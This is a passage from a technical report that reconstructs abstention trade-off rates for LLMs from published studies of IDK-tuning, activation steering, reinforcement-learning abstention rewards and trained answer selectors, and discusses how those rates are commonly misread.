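The researchers tested strengths (m) from −32 to 32 at every layer on 128 further pairs, running each condition three times. They reported how often the model abstained on the invented questions and on the real ones. These two rates are similar to A and E. In some middle layers, positive strengths raised both rates, and even moderate ones caused a lot of needless abstention. Negative strengths lowered abstention on the invented questions. For example, before the intervention the model correctly replied that the Eco Tough-Guys, a fictional baseball team, wasn't a recognised team, but with m at −16 it gave a date for the team's last no-hitter.

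The unsteered model rarely abstained on real questions, so it started near the left edge of the plot. Negative steering therefore had almost no needless abstention to remove and mostly moved the model straight down, which is a bad trade for any λ above zero. Positive steering moved it up and to the right, which can be worthwhile if errors are serious enough. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect in a single run, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result.

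Itai and colleagues graph each rate against m. Plotting the two against each other, with m written next to each point, would give a trade-off curve, as long as both rates come from the same layer. It would differ from a threshold curve in a few ways:

- Steering changes how the model generates its whole reply, so it may decline a question at m = 8 and answer it at m = 16. Nothing guarantees that the rates rise steadily.
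- It may also change the answers themselves. The judge in the study checked only whether the model abstained, so the score formula could be wrong by an unknown amount.
- "Answerable" here means that the question names something real, whether or not the model knows the answer.
- At a strength of 32, more than 10% of replies broke down in some conditions, for example into repeated words. Those points shouldn't go on the curve.

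Steering along the missing-knowledge direction also changed how often the model declined ambiguous questions and harmful requests. A developer who used it to make the model answer more factual questions would therefore need to recheck that it still refuses harmful requests.

### Common misreadings

A point can move when the reference labels change, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, switching from the base model's answers to the trained model's own forced answers lowered E from 10% to 8.6%. If each model on the plot is scored with labels from its own answers, differences of this size may have nothing to do with abstention. Mixing also stops working because the denominators no longer match.

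The mix of questions can move a point much further. The earlier model that abstained at random within an easy set and a hard set had a pooled E of 17% and A of 73% when the sets were the same size. With three times as many easy questions as hard ones, it would have an E of 12.5% and an A of 62.5%. Results from two papers that pool the same test sets in different proportions therefore can't be compared on one plot, and even within one paper it is safer to plot each set separately.

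Joining the points with a line is misleading when the models don't all vary the same setting. A line through the light, medium, other-loss and heavy models would suggest a single method with an adjustable setting, even though one of the four was trained with a different loss. Software that joins points from left to right also hides reversals like the one on PopQA, because it ignores the order of the settings.

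The area under a curve drawn through a handful of points depends on how many settings were trained as well as how good they are. With only the medium setting joined to the two corners, the area is 0.75. Adding the light and heavy settings raises it to 0.81, though the medium model hasn't changed. More than three-quarters of that 0.81 lies to the right of the heavy setting, where no model was trained. Terven and colleagues' areas are sounder, at 0.779 for the original confidence score and 0.852 for the learned selector. Both come from ranking the same 1,784 candidate answers, and a threshold can be set between any two different scores.

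## What did the original [IDK]-token experiment show?

Cohen and colleagues called their training method IDK-tuning. They ran the experiment in 2024 on models that are small by today's standards, so the results don't show what current methods can do, but the experiment still matters as the source of the two rates. They computed abstention recall (A) and the erroneous-abstention rate (E) only for variants of the method, so readers have to estimate both rates for the main results from precision and recall.

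### How the training works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in real text. The ordinary loss is −ln g, where g is the probability the model gave to the correct token, the one that comes next in the text. In effect, the target is 100% on that token and zero on all others.

IDK-tuning continues this training on a finished model, with one new token, [IDK], in its vocabulary. For each position in the text:

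1. The model assigns a probability to every token, including [IDK]. Call the highest of these m and the probability of [IDK] k.
2. If the correct token has the highest probability, the loss is the ordinary one plus a penalty for any probability on [IDK]: −ln g − ln(1 − k).
3. If some other token has the highest probability, a share u of the target moves from the correct token to [IDK], and the loss becomes −(1 − u) ln g − u ln k.

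The share that moves is:

u = Π × (1 − g/m)

Cohen and colleagues call this the "Uncertainty Factor" and write it as λ. This report uses u instead because λ already stands for the penalty on a wrong answer. Π is a cap between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.5 without tuning.

Nobody has to label which facts the model knows, because each prediction can be checked against the text itself. Konstantin Dobler names this as one of the method's two new features, along with the use of a token to represent uncertainty, in *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview published by HPI, the institute where two of the researchers were doctoral students.

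### One prediction, worked through

In a made-up example, the training text contains "Paris is the capital of France". After the first five words, the model assigns a probability of 50% to "Germany", 20% to "France" and 1% to [IDK], with the remaining 29% spread over other tokens.

"Germany" has the highest probability, 0.50, so u = 0.5 × (1 − 0.20/0.50) = 0.30. The target becomes 70% "France" and 30% [IDK]. The loss is −0.7 ln 0.20 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or 2.51, compared with 1.61 under the ordinary loss.

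The direction in which the loss pushes the model matters more than the size of the loss. If we treat u as fixed during the update, this kind of loss pushes each token's score by the token's target probability minus its current probability.

| Token | Current probability | Push, ordinary loss | Push, IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| [IDK] | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| Germany | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
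| All others | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Both losses lower the wrong answer's score at the same rate. IDK-tuning gives [IDK] part of the increase that would otherwise go to the correct answer, so the model still learns the fact, but more slowly.

Now suppose the model has improved and gives "France" 60% and [IDK] 5%. The correct token is on top, so u is zero and the penalty applies. The penalty adds only 0.05 to a loss of 0.51, but it doubles the downward push on the score of [IDK], from 0.05 under the ordinary loss alone to 0.10. The push doubles for any value of k.

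The name "Uncertainty Factor" is slightly misleading, because the factor, u, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below the leading token's. Confident mistakes therefore produce the strongest push towards [IDK]. If the correct answer is "France" and the model gives "Germany" 90% and "France" 1%, u is 0.49. If it gives them 21% and 20%, u is only 0.02, even though the model is much less certain.

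### How [IDK] can win with half the target

With Π at 0.5, the correct token always keeps at least half the target probability. [IDK] can still become the model's top prediction, because the correct token varies from sentence to sentence while [IDK] stays the same.

Suppose the model can't tell which of ten answers is right for a type of sentence, and each is right equally often in the training text. If [IDK] always receives 40% of the target probability, the other 60% averages out to 6% for each answer across these sentences. The model therefore does best by making [IDK] its most probable token.

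The same mechanism also applies when the next word doesn't depend on a fact. A sentence beginning "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "meeting", and predicting the wrong one doesn't show a lack of knowledge, but IDK-tuning still treats it as a mistake. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the new loss to tokens such as names, which carry more factual information, but they didn't test this.

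### Training runs that collapsed

In the main run, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on a random sample of The Pile for 1,024 steps, each on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 1.07 billion tokens. They also tuned Pythia models of several sizes and BERT, which is older and much smaller than Mistral-7B.

Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed. The model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] regardless of the text, which would put A and E both near 100%, at the upper right corner of the trade-off plot. The formula helps explain why this state is dangerous. Once [IDK] replaces the correct token as the top token, the penalty no longer applies, and part of the target moves to [IDK] even for facts the model knew.

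With both safeguards, most runs were stable without adjustments for each model. The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, still failed, but in a different way: they came to assign every token about the same probability. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right. The researchers traced this to the starting probability of [IDK], which was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, making the loss enormous. Both models partly recovered but remained well below their original performance. A better starting value for [IDK] might prevent the problem, but the researchers left that for later work.

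### What the trade-off plot showed

In ablations on Mistral-7B, Cohen and colleagues varied the cap Π, replaced the adaptive u with a fixed value equal to Π, and removed the penalty.

Raising Π increased abstention recall (A) and, to a lesser extent, the erroneous-abstention rate (E), which moves the model up and somewhat to the right on the plot. The adaptive factor and the penalty each lowered E with little loss of A, which moves the model to the left. When both were used, E also rose more slowly as Π increased.

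A developer can use Π to choose how cautious the model should be, and the other two components reduce the number of correct answers lost to that caution. They also slightly reduce A, so whether they are worth using depends on how harmful wrong answers are. Mistral-7B's reference accuracy averages 51% over the five test sets, so if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, one point of E is worth about one point of A. A large cut in E then easily justifies a small cut in A, but it may not if wrong answers are several times more harmful.

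The comparison with a fixed u is also less informative than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues don't specify whether the fixed u, like the adaptive one, was zero whenever the model was already right. If it wasn't, the fixed version trained the model to abstain even when it was already right, so a higher E would be expected. A fixed u that applied only to mistakes would be a fairer test of whether u should grow with the size of the mistake.

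### One run per setting

Each point on the plot comes from a single training run and has no error bar. The researchers explained that repeating such large runs with different seeds was too expensive. They also argued that evaluating by prompting involves no randomness. That is true of the model's replies if it always picks its most probable answer, but the researchers could still have calculated confidence intervals to reflect the choice of questions, without any further training.

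The effect of Π is the most believable of the three results, because a trend across several values is less likely to arise by chance than a gap between two. The evidence for the adaptive factor and the penalty is weaker, because the researchers lacked the resources to test as many values of Π with the adaptive version.

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support, since it found the same trade-off in a different kind of training, fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. It used nearly the same loss, with a token called [REJ] in place of [IDK]. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 0.8 made the model refuse more of the questions it didn't know the answers to, but it also gave fewer correct answers to the questions it did know.

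Huang and colleagues also found that removing the penalty lowered accuracy in all three models. This supports keeping the penalty, but it doesn't directly confirm the effect on E, because the models in that test could not output [REJ] and so never abstained.

### The main results

Cohen and colleagues reported the finished method's precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, and its recall, which here means ordinary accuracy, not abstention recall. The table lists precision, then accuracy, in percent. Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD are parts of LAMA.

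| Method | Google-RE | T-REx | SQuAD | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, always answers | 48.1 / 48.1 | 71.2 / 71.2 | 45.8 / 45.8 | 52.0 / 52.0 | 35.5 / 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 60.0 / 40.0 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 64.6 / 20.6 |
| P(True) | 54.4 / 44.5 | 73.8 / 65.1 | 54.9 / 41.0 | 58.8 / 47.5 | 40.3 / 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.1 / 38.9 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 68.7 / 20.4 |
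| IDK-tuning | 71.1 / 40.6 | 88.5 / 65.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 | 72.5 / 52.0 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

The three baselines use the original model without further training. The confidence threshold withholds an answer if the model gave the answer's first token a probability below a cut-off tuned on separate questions. P(True) prompts the model to evaluate whether its own completion is true and withholds the answer unless the model outputs "true". Semantic entropy, described earlier, gives an answer only if most of several sampled completions agree.

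IDK-tuning has the highest precision on every set, but its lead over semantic entropy is only 0.5 to 1.8 points on the three parts of LAMA. Without error bars, leads this small are best treated as ties. The lead is 4 points on TriviaQA and more than 9 on PopQA.

If the researchers used all 14,000 PopQA questions, the lead on PopQA is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. IDK-tuning would have answered about 3,700 of them, which gives its precision a margin of error of about 1.3 points. A second training run might still give a different result. Semantic entropy also requires several completions for every question, while IDK-tuning requires one compute-intensive training run and then a single completion per question.

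### Rebuilding the rates for PopQA

The values of A and E in the rest of this section are reconstructions from that table, not figures that Cohen and colleagues published. For PopQA, the steps per 1,000 questions are:

1. The base model gets 35.5% right, which is 355 questions, and the other 645 wrong.
2. The tuned model gets 205 right. These are 78.1% of the answers it gives, so it gives 205/0.781 = 262 answers.
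3. It therefore gets 262 − 205 = 57 wrong and abstains on 1,000 − 262 = 738.
4. Only 645 of those abstentions can fall on questions the base model got wrong. At least 738 − 645 = 93 must fall on questions it got right.
5. So E is at least 93/355, or 26%.

The tuned model declined to complete at least a quarter of the PopQA facts that the base model could complete. This minimum holds no matter which answers changed.

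The simplest assumption that gives a single estimate is that every correct answer the model lost became an [IDK] and that it gained no new correct answers. Under that assumption, the model withheld 355 − 205 = 150 correct answers, so E = 150/355, or 42%. All 57 of its wrong answers are then on questions the base model also got wrong, so A = (645 − 57)/645, or 91%.

That assumption is stricter than necessary. Let p be the base model's accuracy, r the share of all questions the tuned model gets right, and w the share it answers wrongly. Let d be the share that changed from wrong to right, minus the share that changed from right to wrong. Then:

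E = (p − r + d)/p

A = 1 − (w + d)/(1 − p)

The estimates depend only on d, the difference between gains and losses, so they hold if the two cancel. E is at its minimum of 26% if all 57 wrong answers replaced correct ones and the model gained nothing, which makes d −5.7 points and A 100%. If the model instead had a net gain of 10 questions, E would be 45% and A 90%.

The evidence suggests that d was small on PopQA. A copy of Mistral-7B trained on the same text with the ordinary loss scored 35.2%, 0.3 points below the base model. In the hand-sorted sample of errors, 9% had replaced a correct answer. At that rate, about 5 of these 57 would have done so. An E near 42% is therefore much more plausible than one near 26%.

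### TriviaQA and the confidence threshold

On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives very different results. The base model gets 520 of 1,000 questions right and 480 wrong. The tuned model also gets 520 right, and its precision is 72.5%, so it answers about 520/0.725 = 717 questions. It therefore gets 197 wrong and abstains on the other 283. Under the simple assumption, E = (520 − 520)/520, or 0%, and A = (480 − 197)/480, or 59%.

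With a confidence threshold, the base model gets 411 questions right at a precision of 70.4%, which implies 584 answers, 173 of them wrong. The erroneous-abstention rate E is then (520 − 411)/520, or 21%, and the abstention recall A is (480 − 173)/480, or 64%. These two figures are more reliable than those for the tuned model because a threshold, unlike tuning, can't change the base model's answers.

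IDK-tuning withholds fewer correct answers, while the threshold prevents more errors. But the threshold has a higher abstention recall (A) only because it abstains more often, on 42% of questions compared with 28%. If 21% of the tuned model's answers were discarded at random, it would have 411 correct answers, the same as the threshold, but 156 wrong ones compared with the threshold's 173. Its erroneous-abstention rate (E) would match the threshold's at 21%, and its A would be higher, at 67.5%, so the tuned model with random abstention would outperform the threshold.

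An E of exactly zero is hard to believe, though, because it would mean that none of the 283 answers the model withheld was correct. If 9% of its 197 wrong answers replaced correct ones, as in the hand-sorted sample, it lost about 18 correct answers this way and must have gained at least that many elsewhere to end with as many as before. If it gained more, it must also have withheld some correct answers. "Near zero" is therefore fair only if the gains were close to 18.

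### All five sets

The table applies the simple assumption to each set.

| Test set | Base accuracy | E, IDK-tuning | A, IDK-tuning | E, threshold | A, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 71.2% | 8% | 70% | 11% | 46% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 0% | 59% | 21% | 64% |
| Google-RE | 48.1% | 16% | 68% | 17% | 49% |
| SQuAD | 45.8% | 3% | 68% | 27% | 66% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 42% | 91% | 42% | 82% |

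IDK-tuning dominates the threshold on the three parts of LAMA, and on PopQA it has a higher A at almost the same E. Some of these comparisons are fragile. On SQuAD, the copy trained with the ordinary loss scored 2.2 points above the base model. If the IDK-tuned model gained as much from the text, its E on SQuAD would be 8% and its A 64%, so it would no longer dominate the threshold there.

The simple assumption fails for semantic entropy. Its accuracy on TriviaQA is 52.5%, half a point above the base model's, which gives an E of −1%. A rate can't be negative, so the method must have correctly answered some questions that the base model got wrong. It can do this because it picks from several sampled completions instead of using the model's usual one.

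The table shows unusually high abstention on PopQA, and BERT shows a similar pattern. On the SQuAD part of LAMA, where BERT originally got 9.5% right, the same calculation gives an E of 33% and an A of 98%. On T-REx, where it got 59.8% right, the rates are 11% and 50%. The tuned models seem to abstain most readily on whole categories of question they are bad at, even when they know the answer to a particular question, but there are too few datasets to establish this relationship.

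### Was the loss small?

In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe the method as causing a "small loss of encoded knowledge". That is fair for TriviaQA, where accuracy didn't change, and SQuAD, where it fell by 1.5 points. Averaged over the five sets, however, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, from 50.5% to 44.6%, a loss of about one correct answer in eight. On PopQA it fell by 15 points, a large loss equal to 42% of the base model's correct answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge decreases on some tasks, but a fall in percentage points looks smaller than the same fall expressed as a share of what the model knew, which is what E measures.

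On PopQA, IDK-tuning removed 150 correct answers per 1,000 questions, but it also removed 588 wrong ones, nearly four errors for every correct answer. That is worthwhile unless an error does less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. The simpler threshold method kept practically the same number of correct answers, 206, but left 113 errors instead of 57. The tuned model withheld the most on PopQA, yet this is also one of the sets where it most clearly outperformed the threshold.

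"Encoded knowledge" is the other doubtful part of the phrase, because accuracy falls equally whether the model withholds an answer still stored in its parameters or training has erased that answer. When the researchers blocked [IDK] and asked the tuned model to write summaries, its scores on three of their test sets were at most 0.3 points below the base model's, so general damage seems unlikely. But summarising a supplied text requires little factual recall. Running PopQA with [IDK] blocked would show how many of the 150 answers the model could still produce. The researchers released their tuned models, so anyone with the hardware could run this test.

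It is also unclear how much the training improved the model's internal signal of whether its answers will be right, as opposed to making it more ready to abstain. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its next answer would be right. They report that IDK-tuning improved these predictions on average and made the signal appear in earlier layers. But their results for the best layer on each of 16 test sets are mixed. The classifier's accuracy was higher for the tuned model than for the base model on PopQA (82.9% vs. 74.7%) but lower on TriviaQA (69.3% vs. 76.0%). It was higher for the tuned model on only seven of the 16 test sets, and slightly lower on average (67.3% vs. 68.9%).

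## What do the two rates show about later training methods?

Since IDK-tuning, researchers have rewarded models for abstaining, rewritten their training answers, and trained separate components to select which answers to release. Any of these methods can make a system abstain more, but it is harder to tell whether the system achieves a better trade-off than a simple confidence threshold could. The papers below mostly report other measures, so the values of A and E in this section are reconstructed from their published numbers.

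### Reinforced Hesitation on mathematics problems

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. It uses reinforcement learning. The model samples several replies to each problem, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. They trained a separate model for each value of λ.

One of their tests used Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each trained model attempted each of 2,538 problems 16 times.

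| λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | (reference) | (reference) |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 8% | 49% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 29% | 74% |

The last two columns use the λ = 0 model as the reference because it almost never abstains. For each other model, the researchers listed the problems on which at least half of its 16 replies were abstentions, then checked how the λ = 0 model did on them. The λ = 10 model's list has 878 problems. The λ = 0 model was right on them 75.2% of the time and wrong 24.6% of the time, equivalent to about 660 correct answers and 216 errors. Over the whole test, it gave the equivalent of 2,246 correct answers and 290 errors. For the λ = 10 model, E is therefore 660/2,246, or 29%, and A is 216/290, or 74%.

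Using only the totals would have given a misleading A for the λ = 1 model. Its wrong answers fell by 45%, but it abstained on problems that account for only 35% of the reference model's errors. Some of the other errors became correct answers, possibly because malformed replies, which count as wrong, fell from 1.6% to 0.2%.

With each increase in λ, the models withheld more correct answers per error prevented than with the one before. The ratio was about 0.5 from λ = 0 to λ = 1, about 2 and 3.4 for the next two increases, and nearly 7 from λ = 5 to λ = 10. These ratios are reasonable for the corresponding penalties, since an error at λ = 10 cancels out ten correct answers. The models therefore abstained roughly as much as their rewards should have led them to.

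### Was it a better curve than a confidence threshold?

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with RLCR, a method that trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. For each λ, they withheld RLCR's answers whenever the stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ), the cut-off that would be best if the confidence were accurate. They didn't try a threshold on the λ = 0 model, which would have been the most direct comparison.

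A threshold can't change the answers, so RLCR's two rates follow directly from its totals, with its own unfiltered answers as the reference.

| λ | E, Reinforced Hesitation | A, Reinforced Hesitation | E, RLCR | A, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35% | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 8% | 49% | 9% | 49% |
| 10 | 29% | 74% | 52% | 77% |

RLCR and Reinforced Hesitation are practically tied at λ = 1 and λ = 5. RLCR's points for λ = 2 and λ = 5 coincide because the model's stated confidence rarely fell between the two cut-offs. At λ = 10, RLCR withheld half of its correct answers but prevented only slightly more errors than Reinforced Hesitation.

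Part of Reinforced Hesitation's published advantage over RLCR comes from where RLCR's cut-offs fell. At λ = 2, Reinforced Hesitation scored 4.4 points more per 100 problems, but the gap would have been about 1 point if RLCR had used its λ = 1 cut-off. At λ = 10, using the λ = 5 cut-off would have reduced the gap from 18.6 points to about 12. At λ = 5, the gap was 4 points, and none of the other cut-offs would have narrowed it.

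With mild penalties, Reinforced Hesitation seems to have reached about the same curve as stated confidence, and with severe penalties, a better one. The evidence is limited because the two methods have different reference answers and because the researchers used scores on the same 2,538 problems to choose which saved version (checkpoint) of each model to test.

The models can also be asked in turn, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first one that doesn't abstain. Using the λ = 10, 5, 2 and 1 models this way gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong answers, compared with 87.6% and 6.25% for the λ = 1 model alone. This isn't a clear improvement, because the 0.9-point gain in correct answers came with a 0.65-point rise in wrong ones. The method needs few extra queries, averaging 1.53 per problem.

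### The same method on medical questions

MATH tests reasoning, so a model may fail a problem because of an algebra mistake. Long or confused working can be a clue to the model that something has gone wrong. Factual recall offers fewer such clues. The study's closest test of factual recall is MedMCQA, a set of short multiple-choice medical questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, then also tested the models on MedQA, whose questions describe patients at much greater length.

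The same calculation gives these rates:

| λ | E, MedMCQA | A, MedMCQA | E, MedQA | A, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 60% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 72% | 93% | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% | 94% | over 99% |

The MedMCQA results are much closer to the diagonal than those on MATH. On MedMCQA, the λ = 1 model withheld over a third of its correct answers and prevented 60% of its errors. The λ = 10 model on MATH prevented a larger share of errors while withholding a smaller share of correct answers. Some of these rates may be a few points too high, because a question counts as an abstention if the model declined it in at least half of its 16 replies. For example, the λ = 2 model abstained in 79% of its MedMCQA replies, but this rule counts it as abstaining on 82% of the questions.

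Guessing makes E look worse on these tests. The λ = 0 model got 50.1% of MedMCQA right, with four options per question. By the guessing correction used earlier, about a third of those correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that answered everything it knew and declined everything else would therefore have an E of 33% and an A of 100%. The λ = 1 model had about that E, but it still answered 40% of the questions the reference model got wrong.

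The models did become selective. On MedMCQA, selective accuracy rose from 50.1% at λ = 0 to 59.3%, 75.5% and 87.0% at λ = 1, 2 and 5. But the λ = 5 model answered only 7% of the questions, and the λ = 10 model answered almost none. The λ = 10 reward favored answering only when the model was more than 90.9% sure, and even the λ = 5 model's few answers were 87.0% accurate.

The comparison doesn't show whether reward training works less well for recall than for reasoning, because the medical model was also less than half the size of the mathematics model, and multiple-choice tests reward guessing. The researchers also didn't compare the medical models with a confidence threshold, so it's unclear whether the training produced a better curve there.

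### Why the penalty is an unreliable dial

Choosing λ gave nearly predictable control over the amount of abstention on MATH. Control was less predictable on MedMCQA, where raising λ from 1 to 2 cut the share of replies that gave an answer from 54% to 21%.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found an even sharper change with the same kind of reward on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training with a penalty of 0.25 or 0.8 times a critical value, λ\*, Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained on 1% to 3% of 500 new problems, compared with 2% before training. At 1.25 λ\*, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. At 4 λ\*, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

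The 11% and 1% resemble A and E, although they group problems by several sampled answers instead of a single one. They put the model just above the lower left corner of the trade-off plot, where abstentions are rare but well chosen. Roughly tripling the penalty raised both rates, moving the model towards the upper right.

On closed-book facts, Zhang and colleagues found that even a tiny penalty for wrong answers made models answer much less often. They used TruthRL, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for abstaining. Shifting and rescaling those rewards gives an equivalent penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r) for a wrong answer. When r was −1, abstaining earned no more than being wrong, and the models answered nearly everything. Raising r to −0.9 (λ ≈ 0.05) made coverage drop abruptly. At that reward, a model should abstain only when its answer has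 less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising r further, up to 0, made little difference, which fits the tight clusters described earlier.

One cause may be that this kind of training compares each reply with the others sampled for the same question. Terven and colleagues point out that if none of these replies abstains, raising the penalty for errors in their scoring rule lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The increase then cancels out in the comparison. The penalty affects the choice between answering and abstaining only when some of the sampled replies abstain.

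The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% at step 300. A tester who computed E at step 80 would have rejected the method. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with prompts that stated different penalties. This gave much weaker control over abstention than training a separate model for each penalty. The single model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the five penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

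### Better abstention or better answers?

Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers as well as when it abstains, and neither A nor E measures the change in answers. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with confidence thresholds applied to the starting model at equal coverage, using three models and three closed-book question sets.

When two systems have the same reference model and abstention rate, abstention precision (the share of abstentions that replace wrong answers) determines both A and E. Suppose the reference model answers half of the questions correctly and both systems abstain on 30%. A system with 84% abstention precision has an A of about 50% and an E of about 10%. At 59% precision, A is about 35% and E is about 25%.

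Those two precisions are close to the averages Zhang and colleagues found. TruthRL's abstention precision was 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the probability of the answer's words, so TruthRL seems to have a much better curve than that baseline. But a threshold on semantic entropy, based on ten further sampled answers, had a precision of 84.6%, so measured by A and E, TruthRL on average did no better than a good threshold on the model it started from.

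TruthRL still made fewer errors than that threshold because it turned more wrong answers into correct ones than the reverse, with a net gain of about five correct answers for every 100 it gave. That gain appears in the two cells for changed answers in the six-cell table. The gain benefits users, but a developer could get it from ordinary training for accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models for accuracy alone, then added a threshold on a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When both systems answered the same share of questions, this system's error rate among answers averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. A developer can also change its threshold after training. TruthRL, however, needs no separate confidence estimator, and it did slightly better on average for the two models that weren't built for reasoning.

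Two other methods did worse than simply applying a semantic-entropy threshold to the untrained model. At the same coverage, R-Tuning's answers were wrong 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.6% for the threshold. UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method meant to keep models from collapsing into too much or too little abstention, was wrong 32.0% of the time on average, compared with 24.6% for the threshold. These averages don't show whether the two methods abstained on the wrong questions or gave worse answers to the ones they answered.

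### A trained selector for TriviaQA

Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge the answering model's answers, without changing the model itself. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 training questions four times each, and the selector learned from these 8,000 examples to predict which answers were correct. The researchers then compared the selector with the recalibrated confidence filter described earlier, giving both the same answers to 2,000 new TriviaQA questions.

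Averaged over two confidence thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the selector, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, 0.85, where the filter released two answers in total and the selector released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. At 0.65, both released about 40% of the answers.

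The 0.65 threshold is the better test of whether the selector improves on the filter's curve. Of the 2,000 answers, the filter released about 619 correct and 185 wrong. The selector, averaged over three training seeds, released about 686 correct and 133 wrong. Because the candidate answers were the same, the selector had a lower E and a higher A, however many of those candidates were correct.

The actual rates depend on the candidates' accuracy, which the paper doesn't give. That accuracy must have been at least 46%, because correct answers released by the filter before recalibration made up 46% of all candidates. If it was 50%, the filter's erroneous-abstention rate (E) was 38% and its abstention recall (A) was 82%, while the selector's E was 31% and its A was 87%. At the 0.85 threshold, neither system is better on both rates. The filter prevented every error but also withheld nearly every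 correct answer.

Recalibrating the original confidence score on the selector's 8,000 labelled examples gave no gain, so the improvement came from the selector's better ranking of the answers, not from the extra labels alone.

### Reinforcement learning and a harder test set

In the same study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B to abstain with four variants of reinforcement learning. All four made the model much more cautious. Before training, with only a prompt stating the threshold, it answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions, and 42.9% of its answers were wrong. After training, the variants answered between 27.5% and 46.3%, with error rates from 22.1% to 31.0%. The researchers wanted to test whether particular changes to the training helped, but the intervals for all three of their comparisons include zero.

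The best-scoring trained variant answered 27.6% of the questions, and 22.1% of its answers were wrong. The filter scored higher, even though on average it answered only 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. The trained model hardly responded to the requested threshold, answering only two percentage points fewer questions at 0.85 than at 0.65, so it kept giving answers when errors were penalized much more heavily.

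It is less clear whether this model had a worse curve or was just at the wrong point on it. A fixed panel of 200 questions allows a rough comparison. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model gave about 22 correct and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Mixing two settings of the filter to reach the same coverage would give about 24 correct and 6 wrong. Over all 200 questions, the trained model gave about four fewer correct answers and four more wrong ones than the mixed filter would, a difference too small to show which explanation is right.

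On NQ-Open, the set of search questions, the selector again did better than the filter at a threshold of 0.65. Per 100 questions, it released about as many correct answers (8.0 compared with 7.8) and half as many wrong ones (6.7 compared with 13.4). But only 54% of its released answers were correct, and at that threshold 65% have to be correct for answering to beat always abstaining.

The researchers had calibrated the selector's confidence on TriviaQA, so it was probably overconfident on the harder questions. Strict grading also lowered its score. The researchers accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a listed one after minor clean-up. When they reviewed 150 of the replies, they found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were correct. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate, but correcting those cases raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from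 −0.012 to −0.004 per question. The interval around the corrected score includes zero, so the selector may do slightly better or worse than always abstaining.

### Removing facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to imitate example answers written by people or stronger models. If those answers contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to make confident claims whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing such facts from the examples, using Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on 3,468 prompts.

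Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A stronger model splits each example answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

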